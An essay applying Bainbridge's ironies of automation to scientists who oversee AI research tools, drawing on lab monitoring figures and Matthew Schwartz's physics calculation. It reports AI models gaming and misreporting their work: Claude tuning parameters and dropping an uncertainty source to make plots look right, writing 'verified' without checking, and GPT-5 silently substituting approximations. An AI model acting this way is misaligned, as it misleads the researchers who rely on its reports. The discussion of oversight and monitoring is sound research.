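# Ironies of automation applied to scientists who supervise AI research tools

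## Bainbridge's 1983 argument about process operators

The ironies of automation are problems that arise when engineers automate a task but keep a person on hand in case the automation fails. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge named them in 1983. Writing about industrial control rooms, she argued that automation leaves operators watching for rare failures while eroding the skills they need to handle them. Researchers have since applied the argument to aircraft, ships and cars. It may now apply to science too. Scientists hand calculations, experiments and data analysis to artificial intelligence (AI) tools and then have to decide whether the results are right, which looks much like the operator's job. How closely the two jobs match depends on exactly what Bainbridge claimed and which of her claims hold only in control rooms.

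### The plant and its operator

A process plant, such as a refinery or a power station, makes its product continuously or in timed batches, and its temperatures, pressures and flows must be kept near their targets. Under manual control, an operator does this by reading instruments and adjusting valves. In an automated plant, a computer does most of this work, and the process operator watches from the control room and steps in when something goes wrong. The division of labour varies. Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that normal running and shut-down may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual. Her five-page paper, published in a control-engineering journal, draws its argument from other people's studies and her own knowledge of plants, and reports no new experiment.

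The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter in an American survey of research needs, also described this kind of job. It reported that fifteen years of automation had created more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Bainbridge began her paper by defining an irony as a combination of circumstances with a result that is "the direct opposite of what might be expected", and a paradox as a "seemingly absurd though perhaps really well-founded statement". She took her opening paradox from Bibby and colleagues, who pointed out in 1975 that automated systems still depend on people, since even a highly automated power network needs someone to supervise, adjust, maintain and extend it. She saw an irony behind this paradox, that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

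Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, say they adopt Bainbridge's definition of an irony, but the one they print is stricter because it requires a solution to enlarge a problem and so make matters worse. Bainbridge's own wording requires only an outcome opposite to what the designers intended, such as an operator who becomes more important after the designers tried to make the operator less important. By her definition, a plant can become safer overall and still have many ironies.

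### Two ironies of design

In Bainbridge's account, the trouble begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and therefore try to remove the operator from the system. She pointed out that designers' own mistakes can be a major source of problems once the plant is running. She gave no figures, writing that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and experts may disagree about where an error began.

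Later accidents provide the kind of case Bainbridge lacked. Hollnagel and Dekker point to the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with software that could push its nose down. The software was meant to smooth out differences from earlier models. Boeing insisted that pilots moving from those models needed no training, and neither pilots nor airlines knew the software existed.

Her other irony of design is that the designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person every task the designer cannot think how to automate. These tasks are an "arbitrary collection", not chosen to suit a person, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them. Hollnagel and Dekker cite an example from a hospital study by Cook and Woods, in which anaesthetic teams had received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart-bypass operations. Before each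 procedure the staff had to label the channels, zero the sensors and rearrange the screen, because otherwise they could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call their rearranged display the "normal" screen.

### Five premises

What the leftover tasks do to the person who inherits them is the main business of the paper. Bainbridge does not number her steps, and readers divide them differently (Hollnagel and Dekker count three ironies), but five premises carry the argument:

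1. Automation leaves the operator two jobs, to monitor the plant and to take over when something goes wrong.
2. People cannot stay attentive to a source of information on which very little happens.
3. The skills that the operator needs decay without use and develop only through use with feedback, so present operators draw on skills that their successors will lack.
4. Someone who is not in control of the process lacks a working picture of it.
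5. The owners installed the machine because it decides better than the operator, and yet they ask the operator to judge its decisions.

Bainbridge cited no accidents to support her argument. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Barry Strauch (2017) compares her statements with the findings of accident reports. Strauch spent part of his career at the US National Transportation Safety Board and worked on several of the investigations he describes. Some of his cases illustrate her premises more clearly than her own brief examples do.

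Take-over, in the first premise, means resuming by hand a task that the automation was doing. It requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. Some operators only monitor the process and call a supervisor if the automation fails, but Bainbridge argued that a supervisor without recent practice will be no better placed to take over. Strauch's example is an oil pipeline that ruptured in Michigan in 2010. Controllers in Edmonton, hundreds of miles away, saw the alarms almost at once but attributed them to a harmless gap in the flow of oil, and the supervisors they called in agreed. The controllers restarted the pumps twice, and more than 17 hours passed before an employee at the site told them what had happened.

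The second premise concerns vigilance, or sustained attention to a source where something important rarely happens. Bainbridge cited experiments by Mackworth showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention to such a source for more than about half an hour. She concluded that watching for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. That raises the question of who notices when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

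In the same passage she made a different point, that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. This is usually called automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant because it has usually been right. Unlike a lapse of vigilance, which can happen to anyone within an hour whatever they think of the machine, complacency is a habit that develops from the machine's good record, and even a well-rested person can have it. It can also persist when the record is bad. In 1984 a DC-10 landing in New York came in about 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway, because the automatic speed control had malfunctioned and the crew had not caught it. The investigators partly blamed the pilots' overreliance on a device with "a history of recent malfunctions".

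Automation can also hide the signs that the monitor is looking for. Bainbridge observed that when a controller corrects for a growing fault, the readings stay steady and the trend does not show until it is beyond control. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot steered increasingly hard against the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive, from which the pilots recovered just in time. Strauch treats the case chiefly as a failure of attention after long hours of watching, but it illustrates hidden faults at least as well, because the autopilot's corrections had kept the aircraft on course while the thrust remained uneven.

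For the third premise, Bainbridge compared two operators moving a process from one level to another. The experienced one makes as few adjustments as possible and the output moves smoothly to the new value, while the inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Manual skill fades without use, especially the feel for how large an adjustment to make and when to make it. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced one. On taking over, this operator may set the process swinging, and will then find it hard to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effects of their own clumsy corrections. When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual.

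Knowledge also fades without use. An operator who meets an unfamiliar fault needs a good understanding of how the process behaves to invent a response. People retrieve such knowledge more easily when they use it often, which Bainbridge illustrated by asking readers to think of any subject in which they had once passed a school examination. People also acquire it only by using it and seeing whether it works, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported "some concern" that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

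Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Bainbridge used the word to describe both a job reduced to monitoring and the workers who hold it. A newcomer who never ran the plant by hand has no such skill to lose. That case is better called never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work through which people learn it. Bainbridge's support for the premise is uneven. She cited studies for the contrast between experienced and inexperienced operators, stated without a reference that manual skill decays, and offered the point about later generations as a worry.

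The fourth premise is about the operator's understanding of the current state of the task, which, unlike skill and knowledge, goes out of date in minutes. Bainbridge called it "working storage", though "working picture" is a plainer term. It consists of predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out from the readings, including what to do next, and it takes time to build. She noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such time to prepare and must act on minimal information.

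Strauch's clearest case is the cruise ship *Crown Princess*. Her captain and his deputy entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they raised the limit on its turns to silence the alarms, then left the second mate in charge of the bridge. He saw the turns growing, switched the system off, as standard advice for unfamiliar situations recommends, and steered by hand into a series of ever wider swings. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Strauch compares this to Bainbridge's sentence about the operator who sets the process swinging, which it closely resembles. But Bainbridge attributed the swinging to faded skill, and Strauch does not say that the mate's steering had faded. The case is better evidence for the fourth premise than for the third, because the mate did not know what settings the others had chosen.

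Bainbridge called the fifth premise "a more serious irony". To see that an automatic system is misbehaving, the monitor must know what correct behaviour looks like. In a batch process, the variables have to follow a set course over time, so the monitor needs special training or a special display to know the correct values at each point. A deeper difficulty is that a computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The monitor can only judge whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable. But if the owners brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the monitor has no better standard to judge them by, and Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

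This argument would hold even for an operator whose attention never wavered, so an alarm that compensated for poor vigilance would not affect it. It depends on two conditions: the decisions follow rules that somebody can fully specify, and the check has to happen while the process runs. Strauch at one point quotes the sentence about judging a superior machine and the sentence about needing extra skill at take-over as one passage, although they are a page apart in the original and are supported by different reasons.

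### The conclusion, and a night shift

From these premises, Bainbridge concluded that more advanced automation makes the human contribution more crucial, because people are left with whatever the designers could not foresee or could not automate. It also leaves people less prepared for that work. Bainbridge described this as a paradox in which automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control". Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

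The two halves of Bainbridge's conclusion rest on different grounds. The operator becomes crucial because of the two ironies of design and the first premise. The second and fifth premises explain why the operator is poorly prepared to monitor, and the third and fourth explain why the operator is poorly prepared to take over. If one of these fails in an occupation, part of the conclusion fails with it, but the rest may still hold. Bainbridge acknowledged that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

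She also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators switching the process to manual. She did not say why the operators did this, and a single anecdote is weak evidence. She used it to discuss what skill means to the person who has it. A skilled operator knows that he can cope if the plant fails. Without that skill, the job is "very boring but very responsible" and offers no chance to acquire the qualities that the responsibility demands. Skill is also a large part of a worker's standing, and she thought that operators whose work had been reduced to monitoring would insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the job no longer justified. In support, she cited a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues in which operators reported a stronger feeling of achievement where the process was easy to control and the work offered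 a rich pattern of activities.

By running the plant themselves, the night operators had something to attend to, stayed in practice and knew the state of the process. Bainbridge does not say so, but whatever their motive, they had removed the causes behind three of her premises, although they did the work less well than the computer.

### The argument since 1983

Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, about three times as many as had cited the best-known earlier article on cockpit automation. An editorial for the paper's fortieth anniversary, *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, put the figure at 2,826. In *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby, Wang and colleagues (2012) concluded that heavier dependence on technology increases the need for skilled and well-practised people as the last line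 of defence.

Strauch argues that the ironies remain unresolved, as he puts it in his subtitle, and will stay so as long as systems can have unforeseen faults, because regulators and the public will want a person there to deal with them. He concedes that serious accidents have become rarer. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were common in the United States, but he could point to only two fatal ones between 2009 and the time he wrote. He credits better hardware and software, procedures, oversight and training.

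The concession is compatible with Bainbridge's claim, which was about how ready the operator is when the automation fails. Failures can become less frequent even if operators handle each one worse. But Strauch's method is also limited because he selected accidents. His collection excludes flights and shifts on which somebody took over successfully, so it shows that the ironies occur but not how often.

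Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness (roughly what Bainbridge meant by working storage), has extended the argument to AI most fully. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that people who oversee AI lose skills and situation awareness just as plant operators did, because their position is the same however the automated behaviour is produced. She restates the core of the argument as an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over successfully. Her evidence comes largely from transport. One review she cites found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing.

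Endsley adds five ironies to Bainbridge's list. One, that AI is still not very intelligent, was based on ChatGPT in early 2023 and is now dated. The other four get worse as AI improves. A system that learns and changes is harder to understand. A capable system weakens people's habits of making up for a machine's shortcomings, such as paying closer attention when it is likely to struggle. An opaque system's biases are hard to see, often even for its developers. And a system that answers in fluent, confident prose removes cues that people use to judge how much to trust it, such as the source of a statement.

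Two of Endsley's supporting points bear directly on Bainbridge's premises. The first is that people are poor judges of their own awareness. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how well people thought they understood a situation and how well they did. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. People may therefore not notice that they lack a working picture of the situation. The second point is that people who see a machine's recommendation tend to anchor on it and look for evidence to confirm it. Bainbridge's monitor at least had an independent opinion, however inferior, but on Endsley's account the machine has already shaped the opinion the monitor is supposed to check it with.

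Endsley wrote that relatively little research had examined how AI affects the development and maintenance of the skills people need. Three years later da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, applied both her paper and Bainbridge's to self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments, robots run them and software interprets the results. They expect experienced scientists to lose their feel for instruments and materials, and young scientists never to develop it, and they call both deskilling. Their paper is an opinion article, and the surveys it tabulates record what scientists think of AI tools, not how well those scientists can still work without them.

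## The tasks left to scientists when AI tools do the research

In Bainbridge's first premise, the operator has two jobs, monitoring and taking over. Whether scientists now have the same two jobs depends on how much of their work AI tools do. AI research agents carry out many steps of a research task, such as coding, analysis and writing, with little human input. Self-driving laboratories also use robots to run physical experiments.

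### How much the tools do unaided

The most detailed figures on how far AI automates research are self-reported by AI companies, which measure the use of their own products in their own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under a person's direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had judged this by its own metrics. OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an "automated AI researcher" that could set its own research questions and work with less supervision.

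The intern often needs help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier labelled which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. People still set the research priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

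A November 18 update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finish tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents still failed or needed help on about two in three of the longer tasks. This does not contradict the September claim, because OpenAI defines an intern by what the system can do, without setting a success rate. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, as the Argentine news site Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026).

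The rate varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (the long computations in which a model learns), 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. Monitoring a training run is the part of AI research most like watching an industrial plant, since someone has to notice when a reading goes wrong during a long process. Bainbridge's premise is that a person does this job, but at OpenAI it is among the jobs that agents do best, which is closer to her advice that a machine should do the watching.

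Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own index in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). The index's scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj (2026) reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means AL4, at which the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, at which the AI does large pieces under close human direction, and none had reached AL5.

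Claude models produced these ratings. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had divided each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic says it will bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

Anthropic also described how it oversees its agents, about 30,000 of which are at work at any time on its most-used internal platform. Software screens every action before it happens and in August blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. This is much like the control room Bainbridge described, where people see only what the alarm passes on, and her question about who notices a broken alarm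 applies directly. But the screening is designed to catch dangerous actions and does not check whether an experiment supports the conclusion an agent drew from it.

AI research suits agents because so much of it happens in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that on CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning published studies from their code and data, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. Errors take longer to show in the natural sciences. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that software can check a mathematical proof in seconds, while a quantum-mechanical calculation of a material takes hours and gives only a proxy for its stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and somebody still has to interpret the result. Only a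 minority of the systems the paper discusses operate laboratory hardware.

As an example from laboratories that do use robots, da Silva and colleagues describe a mobile robotic chemist reported by Burger and colleagues in 2020. It searched continuously for better photocatalysts, which are materials that use light to drive a chemical reaction. Researchers set the boundaries of its search, interpreted the trends and decided when to change direction. People in these laboratories also have to watch for chemical hazards, much as plant operators do, and developers have already built a tool, Chemist Eye, to monitor for dangerous conditions. Da Silva and colleagues do not report how often people have to step in, so their account cannot be compared with OpenAI's intervention rates.

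### Six tasks and their counterparts

Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, reviewed the systems that developers call AI scientists and found that most give people the supervisory roles of scoping, auditing and approving. Of the 19 systems in their main table, seven take human feedback mainly on the finished product, four between phases of the project and four on the plan. The other four let a person interrupt at any point.

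Taken with the companies' accounts, this leaves the scientist six tasks, some of which have no close counterpart in a plant.

| Scientist's task | Nearest operator's task | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | None | Owners decide what a plant makes |
| Specifying the task | Entering target values | The scientist also plans the procedure, as a plant's designer does |
| Inspecting intermediate work | Monitoring | The work stays on file, so the scientist can stop and reread it |
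| Judging the result | Comparing readings with targets | A new result has no target value |
| Repairing the work | Take-over | The scientist can often tell the tool what to fix |
| Answering for the result | Responsibility for the plant | The scientist signs a public claim that others may build on |

The first of these tasks is to define the problem before the agent starts. Bisht and colleagues list celebrated achievements of AI in science, including a drug candidate and millions of candidate crystals, and observe that in each case people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. A program such as MatterGen can design materials for whatever property the user names, but someone must first decide whether better batteries depend most on conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture.

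Bisht and colleagues also argue that the tools distort scientists' choice of questions, because researchers drift towards problems with plentiful data and measurable goals. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, in which AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% contraction in the range of topics studied. The comparison is observational, so other differences between fields may explain part of the contraction. If the argument is right, AI tools can make scientists do worse at a task they still perform, for a reason Bainbridge did not consider. Her operators lost skill through lack of practice, whereas these scientists still choose questions, but from a narrower set.

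Researchers at OpenAI already share some of the work of coming up with ideas with an AI tool. Infobae reports that those who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

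Specifying the task puts scientists partly in the position of Bainbridge's designers. A scientist who plans a project badly has to cope with their own mistakes, whereas a plant operator has to cope with a designer's. Her irony about leftover tasks applies less strongly to scientists because they have some say in what to hand over, but it still applies because the builders of most systems decide when a person may comment.

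Inspection seems the task most like an operator's monitoring, except that the scientist may have no alarms. In a small test, Emami and colleagues asked an agent built on GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, to complete ten research projects from start to finish. They supplied a function for asking the user questions and encouraged the agent to use it, but it asked only one question across all ten projects. When it lacked an important resource, it tended to make an assumption and continue.

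In another version, the agent had to ask a question before every action. It asked 92 questions and scored 0.24, compared with 0.39 in the version where it could not ask any. The drop is weak evidence about the value of human help, because no person answered the questions and an automatic message told the agent to carry on. When asking was voluntary, the agent asked only one question, so a scientist who waits for an agent like this to report trouble will usually hear nothing and has to look for it. Looking takes time even at the companies with the best tools. At Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), human review of code has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it.

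### Matthew Schwartz's particle-physics calculation

One project illustrates the tasks of judging, repairing and answering for a result. In the last two weeks of December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. Anthropic published his account on its website in March 2026.

The problem concerned the spray of debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter. Its distribution has a kink, known as the Sudakov shoulder, where the standard approximations give nonsensical results, and Schwartz wanted a prediction that worked there. He chose the kind of project he would give a second-year graduate student, with established methods and a clear end. He was confident that he could do the calculation himself, so he could check every step.

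He first asked all the leading models for the whole paper in one prompt, and they all failed. He then made it a rule to give Claude only written instructions and never edit a file. He could not paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work from two rival models, GPT and Gemini, if he had also obtained it through written instructions. These rules effectively prevented him from taking over when something went wrong, so he could only point out the problem.

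The three models drafted plans and, at Schwartz's request, merged them. Claude divided the result into 102 tasks in seven stages and kept a written summary of each task so that it could look up earlier work. The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours and needed supervision. Claude reported the first stage finished when it had done only seven of the 14 tasks. By the end of the third day it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, but Schwartz found problems when he read it.

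Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the errors that caused the mismatch. When Schwartz asked for an uncertainty band around the predicted curve, with contributions from three standard sources, Claude dropped one source because it made the band too wide, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The resulting plot looked as a physicist would hope. Bainbridge had warned that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by correcting for it, and Claude's adjustments hid errors from Schwartz in much the same way. However, the controller keeps the process steady for a while, whereas Claude's adjustments improved only the plot's appearance. Schwartz concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

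The worst error was in a formula near the beginning, on which the whole paper rested. This factorization formula splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz also missed the mistake at first. He needed hours to establish that the formula was the problem, but only one short instruction to get it fixed. He told Claude that its treatment of particles travelling close together was wrong and that it had to derive a new function from first principles. Claude then corrected the formula and recalculated the parts that depended on it.

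An operator who takes over a plant from its automation needs both diagnostic and manual skill. In Schwartz's case, finding the fault was nearly all of the work. A scientist who lost fluency in doing such calculations by hand might therefore still be able to repair them, as long as they could still find the fault. Schwartz's experience cannot show whether someone without that fluency could find it, because he had both skills.

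Claude also did not choose the right tests for its own work, so Schwartz had to prescribe the standard cross-checks of his field one at a time. One checks that the prediction does not depend on an arbitrary scale used in the calculation, and another compares the prediction with simpler calculations in cases where they should agree. Each check exposed mistakes in the equations or the code. Claude took about five minutes to do one check that Schwartz estimated might take two weeks for a student who did not know the method. A scientist supervising a new calculation has to know which checks to ask for, whereas the designers of a plant have already installed the alarms and decided what counts as normal for its operators.

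He also could not rely on Claude's reports of its own checking. Claude wrote "verified" when it had checked nothing, and it produced verification documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. It also tended to stop after finding one error, so he had to repeat the request until it found no new errors.

Schwartz used GPT and Gemini as additional checkers and took agreement among all three models as a good sign. The additional models helped, and GPT solved the hardest integral. But he found a few places where all three had missed terms. None seemed able to correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinite quantities, and they could not sort out a leftover log(4π). These may be shared blind spots, errors that several checkers miss for the same reason, although Schwartz did not investigate the reason. Accepting whatever the three agreed on would have let the errors through.

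The paper went through more than 110 drafts and came out on January 5, 2026. Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server does not allow it because a language model cannot take responsibility. He thought this was a good point. In the acknowledgements, he wrote that Claude performed all the calculations, that he validated them, and that he is "fully responsible for the scientific content and integrity of this paper".

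He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. He calls this a tenfold acceleration, but his figures for working alone imply between six and eleven times, and nobody did the calculation without AI for comparison.

Schwartz had both of the operator's jobs but not the long uneventful hours. Errors came so often that the work was more like teaching a beginner than watching a reliable plant. His routine has since become more like a control-room operator's. He now runs four or five projects at once, going from window to window to check the output and send the next instruction, and has not compiled a program himself for months. He has gone back to writing his own papers, though, because he enjoys it and it helps him think. Bainbridge's night-shift operators also preferred to do some of the work themselves, but could do so only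 when no manager was there.

The account covers only one expert and one project, and it appeared on the website of the company that sells Claude. Its long list of failures is easier to believe than its estimate of time saved, because admitting failures doesn't promote the product. Schwartz also chose a problem he could solve himself, which gave him the best possible chance of catching mistakes. Newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since come out, and some of the mistakes he described may have become rare. He expected AI to reach the level of a new PhD or a postdoctoral researcher by about March 2027.

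Other scientists describe a similar division of labour. The Rutgers physicist David Shih had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, do all the hands-on work in developing a method for simplifying equations. According to the university's article *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence*, Claude Code sometimes repeated the same errors, and Shih had to check its work carefully. Emami and colleagues retell two more published cases. In one, an expert in the theory of computation corrected a false assumption in a proof that Gemini 3 Pro was drafting. In the other, a fusion researcher caught GPT-5 replacing full numerical solutions with coarse approximations without reporting the change. In all three projects, the person checking knew the subject well.

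A supervisor cannot always take over when an AI tool fails, because the problem may be beyond the supervisor too. *The Last Astronomers* (Joshua Sokol, 2026), a feature in the journal *Science*, describes how Cecilia Garraffo, an astrophysicist in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative to Einstein's theory of gravity. Claude claimed to have something interesting and wrote an impressive-looking paper, but Garraffo found only existing ideas in a convoluted form. She knew enough to reject the paper but could not solve the problem by hand. The best she had was an approximate numerical solution from a neural network she had trained.

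### Researchers who extend Bainbridge's argument

Da Silva, Du and Eyal apply Bainbridge to science more directly than anyone else. They assume that people will stay in the laboratory and ask how they can remain usefully engaged with systems whose workings they cannot inspect. They argue that overreliance and deskilling make each other worse. Overreliance lets systematic errors into the work, and deskilling keeps scientists from recognising those errors until it is too late. They think this can happen even when the AI takes only routine jobs, because chemists draw on unwritten knowledge to do them well. They also blame research policy, which in their view rewards AI-driven output and underfunds the slow work of validation.

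The hopeful part of their thesis is that scientists have begun to push back. They cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% to 62% between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the share who worried about hallucinations (plausible but false statements by an AI model) rose from 51% to 64%. Under automation complacency, one would expect worry to fade as people got used to the tools. But a worried researcher may still not check the output, and the survey figures do not show who did.

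Their main cautionary example is the A-Lab, an automated laboratory that claimed to have made new materials. Other chemists disputed those claims. They contrast the A-Lab with a successful project by Szymanski and colleagues in which, they say, people stayed closely involved in validation. The references for the two projects list the same first three authors, and the titles differ by one word. The warning and the success may therefore be the same project, which would leave the mobile robotic chemist as their only clear example of oversight that worked.

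They want researchers to register their models, training data and validation plans in advance, as they would for a clinical trial. They also want journals to give reviewers a checklist for work that uses AI, and funders to require applicants to explain how human oversight will operate. These measures would add checks on the scientist's work, but none would give the scientist the regular practice that Bainbridge thought operators lacked.

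*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives practice more attention and applies Bainbridge to AI agents of every kind. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because extended use of AI weakens the abilities people need to supervise it. Its proposed remedies include interfaces that make people pause at important points, rotation of supervisors, and procedures to preserve their skills. The paper summarises Bainbridge as saying that operators' skills and awareness decline as automated systems become more capable. She made the narrower claim that skills decline from lack of use, so someone who kept practising by hand need not lose any skill, even when working with a very capable system.

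Mitchell and colleagues also point out that the person who uses an agent is usually the person who oversees it, and so has to pursue a goal while doubting the means. The comparison with a plant can obscure this, because an operator can shut down a pump without any personal stake in the batch. Schwartz wanted the paper, and he had to keep looking for reasons why it was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop as well, in which careless supervision today may shape future agents because developers train models on human feedback.

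Part of their argument applies less easily to research. They hold that people must assess agents while the agents are running, since an agent can delete files or spend money before anyone reviews what it has done. A bad draft of a calculation does no such harm, and Schwartz could throw one away. Their evidence for declining skills also comes largely from programmers, essay writers and chatbot users, so it applies only indirectly to experienced scientists.

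Emami and colleagues raise a similar concern without drawing on Bainbridge. They warn that overreliance may deskill scientists, especially junior ones. They want researchers to study the scientist and the agent as a pair, comparing people working with agents against people alone and agents alone. They acknowledge the objection that such experiments are expensive and hard to reproduce, and suggest starting with surveys, activity logs and case studies.

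Sokol found astrophysicists already worried about what would happen if their younger colleagues lost, or never acquired, the ability to do mathematics, write code and reason for themselves. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a postdoctoral researcher, told him that science could then disappear within 50 years, "because nobody will know how to do anything". Córdova Rosado had recently used Claude to write a textbook on general relativity in about two hours, and was checking it for errors.

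## Attention when most results are right

Bainbridge's second premise, that people cannot stay attentive to a source on which very little happens, rests on experiments that Norman Mackworth began in the 1940s. The Royal Air Force suspected that its radar operators grew less attentive during a watch, and asked him to investigate. Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display, the Clock Test, in which a pointer moved round a dial in single steps and the participant had to report the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour, then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Shorter sessions, breaks, feedback and, in the short term, amphetamines all improved performance.

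A fall of about a tenth matters a great deal to an air force, but it is far too small to support Bainbridge's conclusion that people cannot do the job at all. Her case is stronger where faults are very rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper on language models that borrows the idea of vigilance, summarises the research on people as showing that detection gets worse as signals become rarer and watches grow longer.

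Complacency has a different cause. Later, in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance. They compared people overseeing automation of constant reliability with people overseeing automation of varying reliability. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting automation failures. But when people had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently with either kind of automation.

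The participants who missed failures had other work to do and a machine that behaved predictably. Boredom cannot explain their misses, because the people with the dullest job did best. A scientist running several AI projects at once, as Matthew Schwartz now does, is much like the participants who missed failures.

### Reading instead of watching

A scientist can go back and look for an error she missed in a table, whereas a participant in the Clock Test could not go back and look for a missed double step. She can stop when she is tired, reread the page the next morning, rerun the code, or vary an assumption to see whether the result changes. Mackworth's half-hour therefore does not directly limit how well she can check finished work. It applies more directly to someone who has to watch a robot run a reaction, where a hazard may need attention at once.

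Her advantage depends on having something to probe. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 24 automated research systems had made public. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but they had released the random seeds (the starting numbers that let someone repeat a run exactly) or the logs of what the system did for only 38%. A scientist who runs an agent herself may see more than an outsider can, but if the agent keeps poor records, she too has little to examine beyond the finished report.

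Complacency concerns how much a person decides to check, so it can occur without a moving display. A process operator has to stay in the control room until the shift ends, but a scientist works at her own pace and decides for herself how long to spend on a plot that looks right. If the last thirty were right, she has a good reason to spend less time on the next one. Some of this is sensible, since rechecking sound work takes time from other research, but she cannot easily tell when she has cut back too far, because she does not know about the errors she missed.

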